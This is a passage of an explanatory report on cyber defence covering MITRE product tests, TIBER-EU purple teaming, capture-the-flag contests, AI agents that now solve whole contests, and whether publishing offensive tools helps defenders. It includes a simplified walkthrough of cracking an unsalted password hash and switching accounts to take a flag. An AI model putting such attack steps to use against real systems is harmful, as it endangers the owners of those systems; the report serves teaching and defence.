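Shen and colleagues think the products did badly on some tests because each test ran a step of an attack in isolation. Four of the protection tests had formed one continuous attack in the detection part of the evaluation. When MITRE ran them separately, at most 16 of the 22 products blocked any of the first three. Copying the registry looks like an administrator's work unless the product has just recorded the same user downloading a suspicious file. These attacks were also stealthier than the others, which could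 also explain the poor results. But if isolation was the cause, a single Atomic Red Team test may make a product look worse than it would against a real intruder, who has to take many steps in a row.

A good score is also a poor guide to how much work a product takes to run. The results from these four rounds don't count false alarms, so a product that raised an alert for every event on every computer would have scored perfectly. MITRE began testing for false alarms in 2024. Vendors could also change their product's settings during the test. MITRE marked detections that depended on such changes but still counted them in its headline figures. A hospital with nobody to make those changes would probably detect less.

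### Threat-led tests in European finance

European regulators now require some financial firms to go through a much larger version of this loop. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a common framework for such tests, called Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU), in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU*. Purple teaming was optional at first, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* offered advice for firms to use "on a voluntary basis". Purple teaming became mandatory when the ECB aligned the framework with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025).

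DORA requires certain financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. They apply to banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, the largest stock exchanges and insurers, and the institutions that settle trades. Authorities can exempt any of these firms if its risks don't justify a test, and can require other firms to be tested.

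A small control team inside the bank manages the test and at first keeps it secret from the blue team, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. An outside company studies which groups are likely to attack the bank and how, then proposes scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three, at most one of which may be based on an invented or future threat.

The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets such as the payment system. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it information or access, so that one strong early defence doesn't leave everything behind it untested.

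Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The red team has four weeks to submit its report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must write its own report, and the two teams must replay what each did. They can compare the time of each attack step with the bank's logs and see whether the blue team had no record of it, a record but no alert, or an alert that somebody dismissed.

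The control team must also hold a purple-team exercise on topics that the red and blue teams choose together. The topics come from weaknesses the test revealed and, where relevant, from anything the red team could not try. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) suggests discussing, among other things, what the red team might have done differently and how the blue team would have responded. The bank can also use the session to review its planned fixes with the red team.

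The rules allow purple teaming during the attack itself only as a last resort, when the test could not otherwise continue. For example, the blue team might have detected too much of the red team's activity for the test to stay secret, or a real attack might begin in the same week. In one option, which the ECB calls "catch-and-release", the blue team reports each suspicious machine or account to the red team over a private channel. If it belongs to the test, the blue team releases it and the attack continues. The bank still learns whether its staff can detect the later steps, which it would not if the test ended with the first alert.

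Finally, the bank must send the authorities a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must explain the cause, the proposed remedy, who is responsible and when they expect to finish. The articles of the regulation don't require the red team to repeat the attack after the repairs, although the hospital's engineer discovered the PowerShell gap only because someone attacked again. The replay happens too early to test the repairs, and the next required test may be three years away and use other scenarios.

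Few organisations outside finance could copy this arrangement. An external red team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and references from five earlier tests. The hospital's loop covers far less, but it needs only a spare laptop, free software and someone who can write a rule, and the hospital can repeat it every week.

### Whether the exercises improve detection

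The ECB expects purple teaming to improve detection. It bases its guidance partly on experience from earlier tests, but argues for this benefit without giving figures on how many attacks banks detected before and after purple teaming.

A better result on the second run is weak evidence of improvement, because the defenders have just written a rule for that attack. A better test is whether they would detect a different procedure some months later. Many participants in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops wrote rules that missed other versions of an attack, and a purple team that rehearses only one version of each could easily do the same. A convincing study would test organisations with attacks they had not rehearsed, and compare those that had held an exercise with similar ones that had not.

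In MITRE's product evaluations, the average share of recorded steps that also raised an alert rose from 69.8% in 2020 to 85.5% in 2022. The Korean vendor AhnLab's product recorded 52% of the steps in 2020 and 76% in 2022. The tests may well have contributed to these gains, because vendors can see which steps they missed and have a strong commercial reason to do better next time. But MITRE used different attacks in each round, the group of vendors changed, and products would have improved somewhat without any tests. The figures also cover only the software, while a purple-team exercise is meant to improve the people who use it as well.

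Surveys of security professionals also can't show whether defenders who use ATT&CK catch more intruders. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of respondents used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked, but that figure shows only how common the practice is.

The hospital could collect some evidence of its own with little effort. Before an exercise, the red team would set aside a few Atomic Red Team tests for the techniques on the agenda and hide them from the engineer. It would run half of them before the exercise, without warning, and the other half six months later. If the later tests raised more alerts, the new rules would probably be catching more than the rehearsed attacks, though a handful of tests in one hospital could not rule out luck or an unrelated software update.

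## Capture-the-flag contests and practice labs

Defenders have to know what an attack looks like before they can write a detection rule for it or rehearse it with a red team. Many security professionals learn this by attacking practice machines with the same public tools that intruders use.

### Labs, contests and ranges

Breaking into other people's computers is illegal, so a beginner needs a target of her own. Metasploitable is a virtual Linux server that the makers of Metasploit deliberately built with known flaws. She can run it on her laptop next to Kali Linux, a free version of Linux that comes with Nmap, Metasploit and hundreds of other security tools. She scans the practice server, looks up the services she finds, and tries the exploits that fit. If she breaks something, she restores the machine and starts again. Websites such as Hack The Box host many such machines.

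In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams compete for points in security exercises. The format goes back to the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026). In a jeopardy contest, the organisers publish separate tasks in categories such as web, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each task hides a short piece of text, called the flag, which a team submits to score. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable service and tries to steal flags from the other teams' copies while repairing its own.

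*KYPO4INDUSTRY* (2020) distinguishes capture-the-flag contests, which anyone can enter, from cyber defence exercises for professionals, often from the military or government. These exercises usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated company network where a blue team tries to keep everything running during an attack.

More people seem to want the practice material than the contest. picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for students, drew 39,349 participants in 2019. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers then left the tasks online, and that by late 2020 the site had 115,879 registered users and 2,227 classrooms set up by teachers. The tasks have been available all year round since then.

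### One task, from prompt to flag

A task that Mindcrafters solved in a 2026 contest depends on a badly stored password. A simplified version might go like this. The prompt says that Abdul, a photographer, keeps private files on a server, and gives the player an ordinary account there. She looks around and finds a database that every user can read. It contains this line, shortened here:

```
3|Abdul|Photographer|Photos in /home/abdul|f2efc9d909cd...
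```

The last field is a hash of Abdul's password, made with a function called SHA-256. Nobody can run the function backwards, but the same password always produces the same hash. The website CrackStation keeps a huge table of likely passwords with their hashes. She pastes in the hash and gets `shellfish`. Then she switches to Abdul's account with `su - abdul` and enters the password. His folder contains `flag.txt`, and she submits the text in it. In the real task, the login led to a backup script that the player had to examine next.

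A future defender learns from this exercise why a plain hash doesn't protect a common password. If the server had added random text to the password before hashing it, CrackStation's table would have been useless. She also learns the danger of reusing a password and of letting every user read the database.

She learns less about detection, because she can get the flag without looking at a log. Linux normally records the switch to Abdul's account, but the CrackStation lookup leaves no trace on the server. A teacher could ask her to find the record of the switch and decide whether it would look suspicious on a server where staff switch accounts every day.

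### What students learn

Players often publish write-ups of how they solved a task. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, Švábenský and colleagues (2021) collected 15,963 of these solutions, dating back to 2012, and matched them by keyword to topics in formal security curricula. Technical topics dominated, especially cryptography and network security, while human ones such as social engineering received little attention. Keyword matching identifies the topics a solution mentions but doesn't measure what its author learned. The gap is still plausible, because it is hard to turn social engineering into a task with a hidden flag.

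Contests can also teach defence directly. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (2021) describes a game in which industrial programmers mostly write code without known vulnerabilities, instead of breaking into someone else's.

The evidence that students learn from contests is encouraging but often indirect. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of research on school contests, cites one multi-session programme in which students solved more than 70% of the tasks on average. In another, many participants learned to forge website cookies, and some carried out an advanced attack usually taught at university. These results are better evidence than students' reports of enjoyment or confidence, but they don't show how much the students knew beforehand or whether an ordinary course would have taught them as much. A stronger study would test contest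 participants and students on an ordinary course before and after, using tasks that neither group had practised.

A correct flag is weak evidence of understanding, because one student can share it with the whole class. Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture The Flag Games in University Courses*, used contests for graded homework and identified plagiarism as a problem that teachers have to plan for.

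Debono (2026) says in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the team at his security company, OtterSec, would not exist without CTFs. Such testimony is common, and employers have used contest results in hiring. But people who are good at security are more likely to enter contests, so their later success doesn't show how much the contests contributed.

### From attack practice to detection

In Teuwen and colleagues' workshops, experience did not predict the quality of the rules participants wrote. About 30% of the participants had heard of the workshop through a group of CTF enthusiasts. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from knowing how an attack works, which should help an engineer choose what to match. Two hours with an unfamiliar rule language may be too short for that benefit to appear.

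A jeopardy task usually omits the ordinary activity that a detection engineer constantly has to deal with. The practice server has no patients booking appointments and no administrators doing odd but legitimate things, so the player never has to tell an attack from normal use.

Attack-defence contests come closer, because a team can study the traffic to its own service to see how rivals steal its flags. But Debono warns that preparation and contest-specific tricks often matter more than finding flaws or fixing them well. The workshops suggest a more direct solution, since they were themselves a contest, with a leaderboard, in which players scored points by writing detection rules.

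### AI agents in live contests

AI agents did well in contests in 2025, but the best human teams could still beat them. According to Kearns and colleagues, five of eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 tasks in a Hack The Box contest that April. The best AI team finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams.

In November 2025, Hack The Box held a larger contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 tasks over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human teams solved at least one task. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose which group to enter, so the AI teams may also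 have been more experienced or more committed.

By the spring of 2026, agents could finish entire contests of easy to medium difficulty. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) gives a player's account of the BSidesSF contest in San Francisco. Only one team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 did in 2026, and the top ten had automated the whole process, from downloading each new task to submitting the flag. The player, who came fifth competing alone in 2025, estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. He ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a $100-a-month subscription with little more than an instruction to solve the task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could solve everything except a few tasks that involved searching public sources for information.

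The same thing happened in picoCTF, where 14,286 people took part in March 2026. Kearns and colleagues, who work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the contest, compared six years of results.

| Year | Hard tasks solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
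| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

The top 50 teams all solved every task, so only speed separated them. The median time before anyone solved a hard task fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes. Kearns and colleagues could not see what software the players used, but AI is the most likely explanation for the drop. They say the tasks were about as difficult as before. The solutions also came as soon as the contest opened, whereas leaked flags would usually produce a burst of late solutions from weaker teams.

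For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 24-hour university contest with 17 new tasks and 95 participants. They observed AI use directly by giving the 41 participants who joined the study an AI assistant that recorded their messages. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same tasks without human help. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32.

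Players who used the assistant often did worse than the agents working alone, because the players gave it vague instructions or left out details it needed. As the contest went on, many players switched from asking it for help with individual steps to giving it whole tasks.

In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The median solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with about 26 hours in 2024. But the tasks and participants had also changed, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that AI caused the improvement.

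### Bans, separate scoreboards and new formats

Some organisers have banned AI, with mixed success. BYUCTF, run by students at Brigham Young University, had to disqualify 65 teams in 2026 to get a top ten free of detected cheating, according to camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). Not all of those teams had used AI, and the most common form of cheating the organisers detected was registering a second team to get more guesses. AI use was often hard to prove.

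The Swiss contest LakeCTF bans even automatic code completion. The organisers say in *The no-LLM policy* that they won't enforce the ban, since a player can always run a model on her own computer. They rely on trust instead, as they do for the rule against sharing flags. EPFL, the university that hosts the contest, quotes one of its founders as saying that players reacted surprisingly well to the ban at the final.

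Organisers can more easily enforce a ban on internet access or language models when everyone is in the same room. Ten teams played the eight-hour final of the Russian contest CTFZone in August 2026 without either, according to Xakep's *BI.ZONE провела финал CTFZone 2026 в новом формате* (2026), an announcement paid for by the organiser.

Other contests let players choose whether to use AI. The Canadian contest HFCTF had one scoreboard for teams using AI and another for teams without it. Twice as many players signed up for the one without AI, according to team lead dax (2026) in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*. The volunteers had to question teams they suspected of cheating, which some disliked, but they plan to do something similar next year.

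The rules of UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* encourage players to ask chatbots questions or get help with a script, but forbid agents that find the flag with no meaningful human involvement. The division has no prizes, to remove the incentive to cheat for them.

A few organisers have changed the tasks instead. In March 2026, participants in the student contest iCTF built AI agents that had to solve tasks on their own. OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for contests that measure how well a team does, not just whether it finds a flag. Debono's own example is a shooting game in which teams analysed the software and wrote cheats and bots to beat each other. He admits he doesn't know how to adapt the idea to web security or cryptography. HFCTF also tried new ways of scoring, but most players preferred the usual format.

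### Whether AI replaces the practice

kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a former member of a leading international team, argues that AI has taken away what made contests useful to beginners. A newcomer used to be able to watch herself rise through the rankings as she learned. If the teams above her use agents, she has to use one as well or see no progress for her effort, and the effort is what teaches her. kabir.au recommends practice labs instead, where nobody gains much by cheating.

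The results from picoCTF are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Of 800 players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their position relative to the field, compared with 41% of the 3,824 who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later players relied on AI and learned less. But newcomers have become much stronger, so a returning player can learn as much as before and still fall in the rankings. The earlier group also played its second contest in 2022, an unusual year with more tasks for beginners.

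Some players didn't understand what their agents were doing. Several agents in picoCTF found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Their owners then complained to the organisers about being disqualified or about the websites.

AI can also help beginners attempt tasks that would otherwise be too hard. Nearly half of active newcomers to picoCTF solved at least one hard task in 2026, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. Tang and colleagues found that some players with little or no experience used an AI assistant to learn the concepts they were missing, then solved tasks they could not have approached alone. Others repeated the same request until an answer worked. The study didn't test either group afterwards without the assistant, so it can't show how much they remembered.

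A high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Kearns and colleagues, included such a test. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. If learning security works similarly, UMassCTF's distinction between asking questions and handing over the task is sensible, though time pressure gives players a strong incentive to hand over the task.

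AI agents have more clearly reduced the value of contests for ranking people than for practice. An employer can no longer tell from a high place in an open online contest whether an applicant can find a flaw without an agent. Supervised finals still show this, but few people reach them. Learners in a lab can get as much from a task as before if they work through it themselves. The picoCTF organisers now plan tasks that also require players to explain their method.

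Players are less pessimistic than the essays about the death of CTFs. *CTFs and AI* reports that only about 20% of respondents to a survey after the 2026 Ph0wn contest objected to AI. But the survey would have missed people who had already given up on contests.

### Tasks that also teach AI models

Contest organisers often publish their tasks afterwards, and players add write-ups. For example, pwn.college's *UTCTF 2026* turns a March 2026 contest into a permanent practice lab. AI developers also use this material. Tang and colleagues mention a collection of 100 picoCTF tasks for testing models, and CTF-Dojo, which turns contest tasks into training examples for agents.

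Include Security thinks models do so well partly because there are many public write-ups, and an easy task is often a small variation on an old one. Experienced players told the company that models had more trouble with attacks on symmetric ciphers, which have fewer write-ups. Write-ups that help beginners may therefore also help the agents those beginners compete against.

Old tasks also become less useful for measuring models. *Cybench* (2024) became a common test of AI hacking ability, using 40 tasks from four contests. The tasks range from simple puzzles to realistic break-ins. But a model may have been trained on the solutions to old tasks, and a set of tasks can't rank the best models once they all solve nearly everything, as Claude Code and Codex did at BSidesSF. By July 2026, this had become a general problem for people who evaluate new models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills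 are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

New and harder tasks can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones for a while. In Tang and colleagues' contest, agents running on weaker Claude models all scored poorly, regardless of the software around them, and even the best agent missed more than a third of the points. A security firm had helped write all 17 tasks for the event, so no solution write-ups existed.

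## Whether absorption explains the defensive benefit claimed for openness

Cable and Black of CISA reported a consensus that open security tools do defenders more good than harm, but gave no figures. Absorption could explain this benefit. If engineers turn each public exploit into a detection rule, intruders who download and run the exploit will set off alerts wherever defenders have deployed the rule.

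Defenders gain from this only if attackers use the public tool and change it so little that the rule still matches. The rule also has to be ready before most of the attacks, and many targets have to deploy it. Publishing the tool also must not cause too many extra attacks.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented values shows how these conditions combine. Let *p* be the share of attacks that use the public tool, *c* the share of targets that deploy a rule for it, *r* the rule's recall on those attacks, and *q* the chance that the rule is in place in time. The rule detects a share *pcrq* of all attacks. The model assumes nothing else would detect them.

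Suppose intruders attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, and *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.5, *q* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.6. Of the 1,000 attacks, 600 use the tool, and 300 of those hit a hospital that deploys the rule. The rule is in place in time for 210 of them and detects 126. The other 874 attacks go undetected, compared with all 1,000 if nobody had published the tool.

But publication may also raise the number of attacks by a fraction *g*. The number of undetected attacks is then 1,000 × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *pcrq*), which is below 1,000 only if

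*g* < *pcrq* / (1 − *pcrq*)

In this example the limit is 14.4%. If publication increases attacks by 10%, 961 go undetected, and the hospitals as a group are better off. If it increases them by 20%, 1,049 go undetected, and the hospitals are worse off.

Because the model multiplies the four terms, one low value removes most of the benefit. If the rule is in place in time for only 20% of attacks, the limit falls to 3.7%. If it is in place in time for 70% of attacks but only one hospital in ten deploys it, the limit is 2.6%.

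Some hospitals are worse off even when the total number of undetected attacks falls. With 10% more attacks, undetected attacks fall from 500 to 411 at the hospitals with the rule but rise from 500 to 550 at those without it. The red-team reply *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* argues that restricting tools would handicap the weakest defenders most. That may be true of scanners, which a small hospital can run itself, but a hospital that never loads new rules faces the extra attacks without any benefit from the rules.

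The model leaves out repairs and training, which could make publication worthwhile even if no rule fired. It also leaves out what attackers do with the development time they save. It treats the terms as independent, but organisations that deploy many rules probably also deploy them quickly, and intruders who choose well-defended targets are probably more likely to modify their tools.

### How much attackers use public tools

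A single intrusion can involve several public tools. SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us* describes a break-in by the ransomware group Ryuk, based on a 15-step reconstruction by the security company Advanced Intelligence. The intruders got in with their own malware, then used Cobalt Strike, Mimikatz, the password-recovery tool LaZagne and PowerSploit, along with ordinary system administration programs.

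Each of these tools gave the victim another chance to notice the intrusion. Suppose a hospital has detection rules for three of them, and each rule works 42% of the time, given the same recall and timing as in the example. If the rules failed independently, the hospital would detect about 80% of intrusions that used all three tools. But the failures often wouldn't be independent, because an intruder who turns off logging on a machine can defeat all three rules at once.

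Evidence for how many attacks use public tools is old or indirect. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) searched for Metasploit in almost four years of honeypot records from about 50 sites in 30 countries, each running three decoy machines. In a laboratory, the researchers launched the exploits in Metasploit 2.7 at the same set-up and made about 4,000 recordings of the traffic. About 19,000 groups of similar attacks in the honeypot records matched one of these recordings, but many of the groups had nothing to do with Metasploit and had only targeted the same port.

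To remove the unrelated traffic, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier kept only the groups whose busiest day fell within five days of the matching exploit's release, which left about 700. Activity in these groups peaked one day after the release and had largely ended a day or two later. The researchers had expected beginners, among whom news of an exploit would spread over days or weeks. They concluded that the users were organised people who watched for new releases and tried them at once against as many machines as possible.

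This result comes partly from the method, which discarded every group that peaked at another time. The narrowness of the spike is better evidence than its date. But Metasploit's developers may add an exploit while a flaw is in the news, so some of the traffic could have come from other exploits for the same flaw. That would also explain why some attacks appeared before the release. The total was small, and simple decoys mostly record attackers who scan large parts of the internet. The study therefore gives no usable value for *p*, but it suggests that a rule may have to be ready within a day to catch the first wave of attacks.

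Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer studied which known groups use public tools. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he compared the code of 80 public projects with thousands of malware samples that researchers had already attributed to a group, and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. The groups most often borrowed libraries for running code inside another program's memory, and remote-control programs such as Empire and Quasar.

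Litvak found three levels of skill. Some groups pasted in public code without understanding it and left telltale text behind. Many criminals understood the code well enough to customise it. The most capable groups built it into their own tools or used public frameworks selectively. The Russian espionage group Turla, for example, had been using Metasploit to start its break-ins for two years. If a break-in failed, investigators found only a tool that anyone might have used.

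The map shows which groups have used a tool, but not in what share of their attacks. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, also used the map for detection, proposing YARA signatures based on the compiled code of public libraries, which is harder to disguise than text. By searching for one such library, MemoryModule, Intezer found samples of tools used by the North Korean group Lazarus that almost no antivirus product had detected. This example shows that absorption can work, but also that it can be slow. MemoryModule had been public for years before anyone used it to find these samples.

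Heppner's *How I learned to stop worrying and love 'grey hat' tools* analyses detections by the antivirus company Sophos on its customers' machines. Components from Metasploit appeared in 73% of the 2019 incidents in which Sophos detected any attack tool of the kind that penetration testers use. That is a share of those incidents, not of all attacks, and it includes authorised tests, which Heppner found hard to separate from real attacks, and programs that merely contained some Metasploit code. More usefully, Heppner found that most of the lesser-known tools relied on a few core ones to generate their first piece of code. A good rule for detecting Metasploit's code could therefore also detect tools that the rule's author had never seen.

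The best recent figures come from the incident response firm Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handling off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike's beacon appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and in just 2% in 2025. If the other values in the example stay the same, the limit on added attacks is 5.5% when *p* is 0.25 and 0.4% when *p* is 0.02.

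The drop could be a success for defenders if attackers gave up Cobalt Strike because too many products detected it. The model would not count this benefit, since a rule stops producing detections once attackers abandon the tool. How much defenders gain depends on what attackers use instead and how hard it is for them to switch.

Many attacks involve no public exploit. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used by ransomware groups were first discovered because someone was already exploiting them. About a third of these ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Attackers also ignore most public exploits. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. More than 4,000 of them (19%) already had exploit code, but Flashpoint knew of only 239 flaws under attack in the same period.

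### Whether rules arrive in time

A detection rule can detect only the attacks that come after it is written. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examines the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026 to VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The table, based on that report, shows how long after each flaw's publication the first evidence of an attack appeared.

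| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Shoaib and colleagues found median lags of 12 days from disclosure to exploit and 22 days from exploit to rule. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that a rule becomes available roughly a month after a flaw's publication. A rule with that delay would have been ready before the first known attack for just over 60% of the flaws in both periods.

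This is only a rough guide to *q*, which depends on attacks, not flaws. A rule that misses the first attack on a flaw may catch thousands of later ones. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret for 312 days on average. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. If most attacks on a flaw come weeks after its disclosure, *q* could be well above 60%. If they come in the first two days, as in the honeypot study, it could be close to zero.

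The dates are also less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, collected dated evidence for 3,756 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue of exploited flaws added the entry. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day, some of which attackers had been using for years. In an earlier version of the data, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates when someone had published an exploit. An analyst using that version would have concluded that attackers strike on the day an exploit appears.

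Estimates of the typical delay therefore vary enormously:

| Source | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | Publication to first evidence, all newly exploited flaws | Median 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first evidence, without flaws exploited earlier or listed in bulk | Median 298 days |
| Rapid7 | Time until CISA lists a flaw | Median down from 8.5 to 5 days |
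| Mandiant | Patch release to first exploitation | Mean 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* covers severe, newly disclosed flaws, so it leaves out old flaws that attackers start using after several years. Mandiant's mean time from patch to exploitation is negative because attackers exploited many of the flaws before a patch existed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is released.

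For such a flaw, a rule written from a later public exploit can't stop the first attacks, but the exploit didn't cause them either. Mandiant's figure is bad news for defenders who depend on patches, but it is weak evidence on whether publishing exploits helps or harms them. To estimate *q*, a researcher would need the date of the exploit, the date of the rule and a daily count of attacks for the same flaw.

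### How many defenders deploy the rules

The share of targets that deploy a rule is the hardest term to estimate. Security vendors send out new rules automatically, so nearly all of a product's customers may have a rule within hours, while an organisation that relies on volunteers' rules has to find and load them itself. A deployed rule helps only if somebody reads its alerts. Virkud and colleagues found that two commercial products covered about half of ATT&CK's techniques but had high-risk rules for only a quarter.

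Mandiant's records give a rough idea of how well defenders detect intrusions. In 2025, 52% of the organisations whose break-ins it investigated discovered the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024, according to Kutscher. The rest learned of it from others, such as the police, a security company or the intruders. These organisations had serious break-ins and could usually afford an investigation, so the percentage may be quite different for small hospitals. The figures also don't show whether a rule based on a public tool detected the intruders.

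The example's recall of 0.6 is close to the mean of 0.59 in Teuwen and colleagues' workshops. Recall would be lower against intruders who reword their commands the way Uetz and colleagues did.

### Whether publication adds attacks

The most direct evidence concerns the disclosure of flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws first reported privately to the vendor or security companies (limited disclosure). The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to the researchers' blog post for the LSE.

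After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was no higher. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier paper on 960 clients of a security company, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure, though these were again spread over slightly more targets.

If *g* is zero, any working rule reduces the number of undetected attacks, so these results seem to favour publication. But most of the flaws in the limited-disclosure group also became public eventually, so the studies compare early publication with later publication and can't show what would have happened without publication. They also count only attacks that set off an alert, while the model is about the attacks that don't. Faster attacks also leave less time to write a rule, so publication can lower *q* without changing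 the total.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure did more harm when many flaws came out at once. They suggest that attackers may deliberately take advantage of defenders who are already busy. This could matter more now, since Garrity reports that the number of published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

Bilge and Dumitraş's study compares attacks on the same flaw before and after disclosure, so the hundred-thousandfold increase it found does not show that *g* is very large. An attacker who takes up a new flaw may stop using an old one, so the total number of attacks on hospitals could stay the same while attacks on one flaw multiply. To measure *g* for a tool, researchers would have to count all attacks on a set of organisations, including attacks made with other tools, and compare the total with what it would have been without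 the tool. It is too late to do this for Metasploit or Mimikatz.

### Bejtlich's objection

The volume of attacks depends partly on their cost. Bejtlich points out that for a decade defenders tried to make intrusions more expensive. Meanwhile, researchers and penetration testers developed tools at their own expense and gave them to everyone, including intruders.

He accepts that penetration testers regularly use these tools to get weaknesses fixed. But intruders also download the tools and attack other organisations that have the same weaknesses, and those organisations have to detect and deal with the attacks. He says most intruders now use public tools, but gives no count.

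The usual reply is that capable attackers would build their own tools. They can, since ransomware attacks have used flaws that had no public exploit. Others can buy what they need. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studies a Russian-language market where criminals trade exploits. Attackers went on to use 93% of the critical flaws traded there and 62% of the others. The most discussed exploits were also more likely to appear in attacks.

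But building a tool takes attackers time, as daniel-infosec argued. If a gang that would otherwise spend one month in twelve on development can download the tool instead, it has twelve months for break-ins rather than eleven, an increase of about 9%. That is below the limit of 14.4% in the example but well above the limit of 3.7% when rules arrive late. The calculation leaves out beginners who could not have built the tool, and it assumes that the gang's break-ins are limited by time.

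Litvak thinks criminal groups have a stronger reason than governments to save money in this way, because they have fewer resources. Bejtlich adds that when investigators find a top-tier group using a public tool, they can't tell whether the group has put its own tool aside or never had one. Publication has given the group a new capability if it never had its own tool, but if it put one aside, publication has saved it nothing and may have made the group easier to detect.

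The reply also raises a problem for people who believe in absorption. A rule for the public tool catches few attackers if they would use private tools anyway, because *p* is then low. The rule can catch many if most attackers use the public tool, but then the tool is probably saving them a good deal of work. Defenders gain most from a tool that attackers find convenient enough to adopt but could have replaced with little extra work.

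Practitioners have had to judge this largely without data. Litvak told The Daily Swig that the question was hard and that solid data on the benefits of public tools were missing. He was especially doubtful about frameworks for controlling compromised machines, since they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in.

### Rival explanations

Defenders have become better at some things. SecurityWeek reports that the median dwell time measured by Mandiant, the time between a break-in and its discovery, fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, after a low of 10 in 2023. People who credit openness could cite this drop as the benefit that absorption explains.

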